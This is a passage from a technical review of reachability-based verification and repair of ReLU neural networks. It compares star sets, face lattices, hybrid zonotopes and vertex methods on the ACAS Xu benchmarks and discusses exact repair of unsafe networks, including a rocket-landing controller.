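These constraints confine the pair (x, y) to a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. For the first neuron of the worked example, l = −3 and u = 1, so at x = −1 the triangle allows any y from 0 to 0.5, although the true output is 0. DeepPoly, one of the over-approximating methods that Tran and colleagues compared with theirs, keeps only one of the two lower limits on y, so its approximation is looser.

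If neurons are relaxed, the whole network needs only one star set, however many linear regions it has. That set grows with each relaxed neuron, up to 305 coefficients and 910 inequalities for an ACAS Xu network, so the complaint about linear programs with many variables is justified in this case.

A single approximate star set is often too coarse to settle a problem. Bak and colleagues report that approximate star sets verified 68 of 180 ACAS Xu problems, and that the exact method also solved those 68 quickly. In the one-pixel tests by Yang and colleagues, approximate star sets settled 66 of 100 images when each channel could change by 0.01 and none when the limit was 0.05. The exact face-lattice method settled all 100 in both cases.

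Even so, a quick proof of safety can make it unnecessary to analyze thousands of pieces exactly, and the 2021 method has no equivalent. Relaxing a neuron adds a dimension to the set and turns each vertex into a short segment with two ends, so the number of vertices doubles with every relaxed neuron, as Yang and colleagues explain in their repair paper. Ten relaxations would turn 32 vertices into 32,768. Later in 2021, they developed a compact representation called V-zono to avoid this growth.

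Storing vertices makes it easier to compute an inner approximation of the output set. In their convolutional-network paper, Yang and colleagues rank neurons by their influence on the output. When a low-ranked neuron splits a set, their fast method keeps only the half with more vertices. In the widest of the one-pixel tests, treating only 1% of the neurons exactly left 143 output sets out of about 2.7 million. Every point in those 143 sets is a real output, so the method can find a violation, but it cannot prove safety.

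Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, start from a list of vertices and offer one exact algorithm and two over-approximate ones. They too tested their algorithms on ACAS Xu, which has few inputs.

### Hybrid zonotopes and region-by-region search

Incidence matrices and star sets both represent every piece as a separate object. A hybrid zonotope can hold all the pieces in one object. It adds generators (which play the role of basis vectors) whose coefficients must be −1 or 1. Each choice of these binary coefficients selects one convex piece, which may be empty, so 20 binary coefficients can represent up to 1,048,576 pieces. A ReLU's graph consists of two line segments, and a binary coefficient can select between them.

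This makes the reachable set compact to write down, but a solver then has to search through the values of the binary coefficients to find out whether the set contains an unsafe output, and in the worst case that search is again exponential.

The compact form suits control systems, where the network acts repeatedly and the pieces would multiply at each time step. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) represents the reachable set of a linear system controlled by a ReLU network as a hybrid zonotope at every step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends the approach to networks with internal memory and lets the user limit the number of binary coefficients. The algorithm scores each neuron that can take both signs by the area of its relaxation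 triangle, and relaxes some neurons to stay within the limit. If the limit is high enough, the result is exact. The user can thus move gradually between exact and approximate analysis, whereas a star-set program has to switch algorithms.

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* lists the regions explicitly but completes them one at a time. Each region's activity pattern supplies one inequality per neuron. Most of these inequalities are redundant, and the rest form the region's sides and lead to its neighbours. Identifying the redundant ones generally requires solving linear programs, which is the computation that the incidence matrix was meant to avoid.

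The advantage of visiting regions one at a time is that the algorithm computes each region's final affine function and exact outputs before moving on. If someone stops the program early, the completed regions remain valid. A layer-by-layer algorithm that processes all its sets together has no finished outputs until the last layer. However, star-set and incidence-matrix programs can also finish some pieces early if they use depth-first search, which removes much of the difference. With any of these methods, a partial run can prove a network unsafe by finding one unsafe piece, but a proof of safety has to cover the entire input set.

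## Checking the speed claims, and what the method was later used for

Much of the evidence on speed comes from the ACAS Xu networks, which replace a lookup table that takes up a lot of memory and is slow to search. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The networks score each possible advisory, and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

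Katz and colleagues defined ten safety properties for these networks in 2017. Most timing comparisons use the first four, which apply to most or all of the networks.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Face-lattice time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other aircraft is far away and much slower | The score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 31,312 s |
| 2 | As in property 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the highest score | 255 s, reusing the sets from property 1 |
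| 3 | The other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" never has the lowest score | 511 s |
| 4 | The other aircraft is straight ahead and flying away more slowly | As in property 3 | 296 s |

The times come from *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, the 2020 precursor, whose program stores every face of each polytope instead of the incidence matrix. They must be totals over all the networks tested, because the first time exceeds the experiment's limit of five hours (18,000 seconds) per network. Property 1 takes by far the longest, probably because its input box leaves both angles completely free, while property 3 lets each angle vary by only a few degrees.

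### Faster than what?

The exact star-set method in NNV took 7,457 seconds on property 3 and 1,157 seconds on property 4, so the face-lattice program was about 15 times as fast on property 3 and 4 times as fast on property 4. On property 1, NNV ran out of time on 31 of the 45 networks. Those 31 runs alone would add up to 558,000 seconds, nearly 18 times the face-lattice total for all 45. That ratio is a lower bound, because it is unknown how much longer the 31 runs needed to finish.

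ReluVal, by contrast, was faster than the face-lattice program. It took 467 seconds on property 1 and 56 on property 4, making it 67 and 5 times as fast, respectively. ReluVal bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the inputs, and if the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds, it cuts the input box in half and tries again. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, was also faster than the face-lattice program on the benchmark labelled N4, taking 157 seconds against 803. For that test, Marabou ran in its divide-and-conquer mode, which breaks the problem into smaller ones.

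Some of these gaps reflect the programs more than the algorithms. Yang and his coauthors wrote the face-lattice code in Python, while NNV runs in MATLAB, ReluVal is written in C and Marabou in C++. A four- or fivefold difference in speed between programs in different languages is weak evidence about their methods. The experiments also used default settings, which may suit one tool better than another on a given problem. A 67-fold difference is harder to explain by language or settings.

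Early stopping can't explain ReluVal's advantage either, because property 1 holds for all 45 networks, so there is no counterexample to stop at. The advantage more likely comes from ReluVal's approximations. If loose bounds show that a large part of the input box is safe, ReluVal can skip the linear regions inside it, while an exact reachability method has to process all of them.

In return, the exact output set can be reused for later questions about the same inputs, which is why property 2 took only 255 seconds. But if every further question about the box took ReluVal another 467 seconds and the face-lattice program another 255, the face-lattice program's total time would match ReluVal's only after about 146 questions. A tool like ReluVal is the better choice for checking only a few properties.

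### The missing rival

The comparison with NNV has a different weakness, because NNV did not stay the fastest star-set program for long. The face-lattice paper appeared in March 2020 and does not include a comparison with nnenum, which Bak and Tran's team published a few months later. Bak and colleagues report that their optimisations sometimes made exact analysis of ACAS Xu hundreds of times faster than with the original implementation. On the harder problems, nnenum was often the fastest tool they tried, even compared with methods that over-approximate and refine.

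Dividing one speed-up by the other would not give a reliable comparison of nnenum with face lattices, since "hundreds of times" describes the best cases and the machines may differ. But if better programming and a few extra checks can speed up star sets that much, a 15-fold lead over NNV is not evidence that polytopes with stored vertices are the better representation.

Later repair experiments by Yang and colleagues give an upper limit on the running time of the incidence-matrix method. Their repair program uses the 2021 method to find unsafe regions. On a ten-core desktop computer, a complete repair took 65.5 seconds on average for 33 ACAS Xu networks. That time includes retraining and at least two rounds of reachability analysis, one to find the unsafe region and one to show that none of it remains. The face-lattice program had averaged 696 seconds per network on property 1 alone. The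 group's software had evidently become much faster by then, but the two experiments differ in code and purpose, so they don't show how much of the gain came from replacing the lattice with a matrix.

The comparison by Zago and colleagues has a similar problem. They claim that their exact vertex-based algorithm surpasses the state of the art on ACAS Xu, especially among reachability methods. The two earlier reachability methods they describe are MaxSens, which covers the output set with small boxes, and ExactReach, the inequality-based method that Xiang and colleagues published in 2017. Beating those two would be little evidence of how the algorithm compares with methods that use star sets or incidence matrices.

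Their paper does show what it takes to work with vertices alone. Without a record of facets, the algorithm has to find the edges by optimisation. For each pair of vertices, it checks whether the point halfway between them is also a weighted average of the polytope's vertices with one of the two left out. If it is, no edge joins the pair. The test is correct, but it requires solving a separate small optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each pair, and a five-dimensional box has 496 pairs. With an incidence matrix, the edges can be found by comparing columns of zeros and ones. Their approximate algorithm also merges all the pieces into one convex hull after each layer, which would double the area of the output set for the two-neuron network worked through earlier.

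A competition is a fairer test, because each team can tune its own tool and everyone gets the same problems. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, began in 2020. According to the slides of a talk from that year, *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, teams submitted results for six tools on 186 ACAS Xu problems. In 2017, such problems took anywhere from seconds to days, and some remained unsolved. α,β-CROWN was the overall winner every year from 2021 to 2024. It computes linear bounds for the neurons on a graphics processor and splits neurons only where the bounds are too loose to give an answer. Like ReluVal, it is built to decide whether a property holds and doesn't list the outputs.

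### Thirty-five unsafe networks, or thirty-six

Run times mean little if the answers are wrong, and rounding can introduce errors into these methods even though they are mathematically exact. In ordinary double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero. A neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.3 would therefore seem slightly positive at the vertex (0.1, 0.2), which actually lies on the neuron's hyperplane. On any edge from there to a negative vertex, the program would create a new vertex very close to the old one, and the matrices of both halves would include a corner that doesn't exist. Treating very small values as zero avoids this but may lose a real piece that is extremely thin.

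Published results for ACAS Xu disagree for this kind of reason. Yang and colleagues count 35 networks that violate at least one property. They note that other groups, including the creators of Reluplex, report 36, and attribute the difference to rounding. The face-lattice paper found that Reluplex had wrongly classified one network as unsafe on property 2, which may well be the extra one.

If the tool returns an input that violates the property along with an "unsafe" verdict, anyone can check the verdict by running that input through the network. A "safe" verdict has no equally simple check, so a rounding error that wrongly produced one could go unnoticed.

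### Repairing unsafe networks

Repairing unsafe networks is the most developed later use of the method, and here finding the complete unsafe region is worth the extra computation. Yang and colleagues' program computes all the unsafe inputs and the outputs they lead to, measures how far those outputs are from safety, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce that distance. It repeats these steps until it finds no unsafe inputs, which proves that the repaired network is safe.

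The distance enters the training as a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. For every vertex y of every unsafe output piece, the program finds the nearest safe output ŷ and adds up the distances:

L = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖.

In the two-neuron example with unsafe outputs y₂ ≥ 1.5, the unsafe piece has three corners, with outputs (0, 2), (0, 1.5) and (0, 1.5). Their distances to the edge of the safe set are 0.5, 0 and 0, so the loss is 0.5. Training would push y₂ down at the first corner. For instance, changing the second neuron's weights from (1, −1) to (0.74, −0.74) lowers the largest value of y₂ from 2 to 1.48 and makes the network safe. The actual program sets its target slightly inside the safe set so that the output doesn't end up exactly on the boundary.

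Yang and colleagues justify the use of vertices partly by stating that the unsafe output farthest from safety is always among them. That is true if a single inequality defines the unsafe set, but not in general. Suppose a network has one output, values from 1 to 2 are unsafe, and one piece of the reachable set runs from 0 to 3. The vertices of the unsafe part are 1 and 2, while the worst output is 1.5. Both vertices are on the boundary, at distance zero from safety, so the loss would be zero even though the network is unsafe. This is much less likely to matter when there are many small pieces, because most of them will have vertices well inside the unsafe set. Their better argument is that the vertices are spread over the whole unsafe region and so carry more information than one worst point.

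To help preserve the network's original behaviour, a second version of the repair minimises a weighted sum of the distance to safety and the error on training data. The original ACAS Xu data are not public, so Yang and colleagues sampled 10,000 inputs for training and 5,000 for testing, and treated the original network's outputs as correct. "Accuracy" in their results therefore means agreement with the unrepaired network.

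They compared both versions with ART, a method that Lin, Zhu and colleagues published in 2020. ART also trains networks until it can prove them safe, but it relies on over-approximations.

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Exact repair without training data | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
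| Exact repair with training data | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

On 5,000 test inputs, a mean accuracy of 99.74% corresponds to 13 changed answers per network, and 96.23% to almost 190. The comparison slightly favors the last row, which shows the best of six settings for each network, while ART ran with its defaults. But the exact repair without data used one setting throughout and still did far better than ART.

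Yang and colleagues suspect that the over-approximation caused ART's losses, and their pictures of one network support this. The network violated property 2 but already satisfied properties 3 and 4. Exact repair removed the unsafe outputs and left the rest of the reachable set almost unchanged. ART also removed them, but it changed the entire reachable set for properties 3 and 4.

Exact repair becomes slow when the input region is large. On 33 of the networks, it took 65.5 seconds on average, compared with 89.2 for ART with refinement. The other two networks have to satisfy properties 7 and 8, which cover much larger input boxes. Exact repair took 7,173 seconds on one and 3,635 on the other, while ART with refinement took about 90 seconds on each. Two hours is acceptable for a network that engineers repair once before installing it in an aircraft, but these times suggest that exact repair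 would be impractical for somewhat larger input regions or networks.

### Landing a rocket

The same group also repaired controllers that learn by trial and error, testing the repair on a simulated rocket that has to land on a moving barge. Each controller has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. It must satisfy two properties, which say that it must not tilt the rocket further when the rocket already leans to one side.

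This kind of training has no table of correct answers, so the program instead uses the corners of the unsafe input pieces as starting positions. It runs a landing from each corner and penalises the controller for every unsafe action. A method that returned only one counterexample at a time would supply far fewer starting points.

Yang and colleagues repaired three unsafe controllers five times each. All 15 attempts succeeded, taking two to six rounds and between 5 and 44 minutes. The average reward, which measures how well the rocket lands, rose in 11 attempts and fell in four. They call the losses trivial, which is fair for three of them, but the largest was 16.5%. Results also varied between attempts on the same controller, so it makes sense to repeat the repair and keep the best outcome.

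With nine inputs, an input box has 512 vertices, compared with 32 for five inputs, and each exact analysis takes more computation. In the 2021 version of the repair paper, Yang and colleagues therefore run a fast over-approximation before the exact method. The program discards every set whose approximate output doesn't touch the unsafe region and analyzes the rest exactly, so the filter doesn't change the final answer.

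The filter uses V-zono, which stores a list of base vertices and, for each relaxed neuron, one vector that can be added to or subtracted from all of them. A set with 32 base vertices and ten relaxed neurons is therefore stored as just 32 points and ten vectors. On the rocket controllers, the filter made the analysis 4.7 times faster on average and reduced memory use by 64.5%. On ACAS Xu it brought no clear gain. The filter only helps if it can discard many sets early, and on ACAS Xu its approximations were presumably too loose, or the exact analysis already too fast, for it to help much.

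The Veritex software combines these parts. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues presented it in *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks* at a 2022 workshop on formal verification. Besides the two exact methods, it offers V-zono for over-approximation, and it can pass the unsafe regions directly to the repair program.
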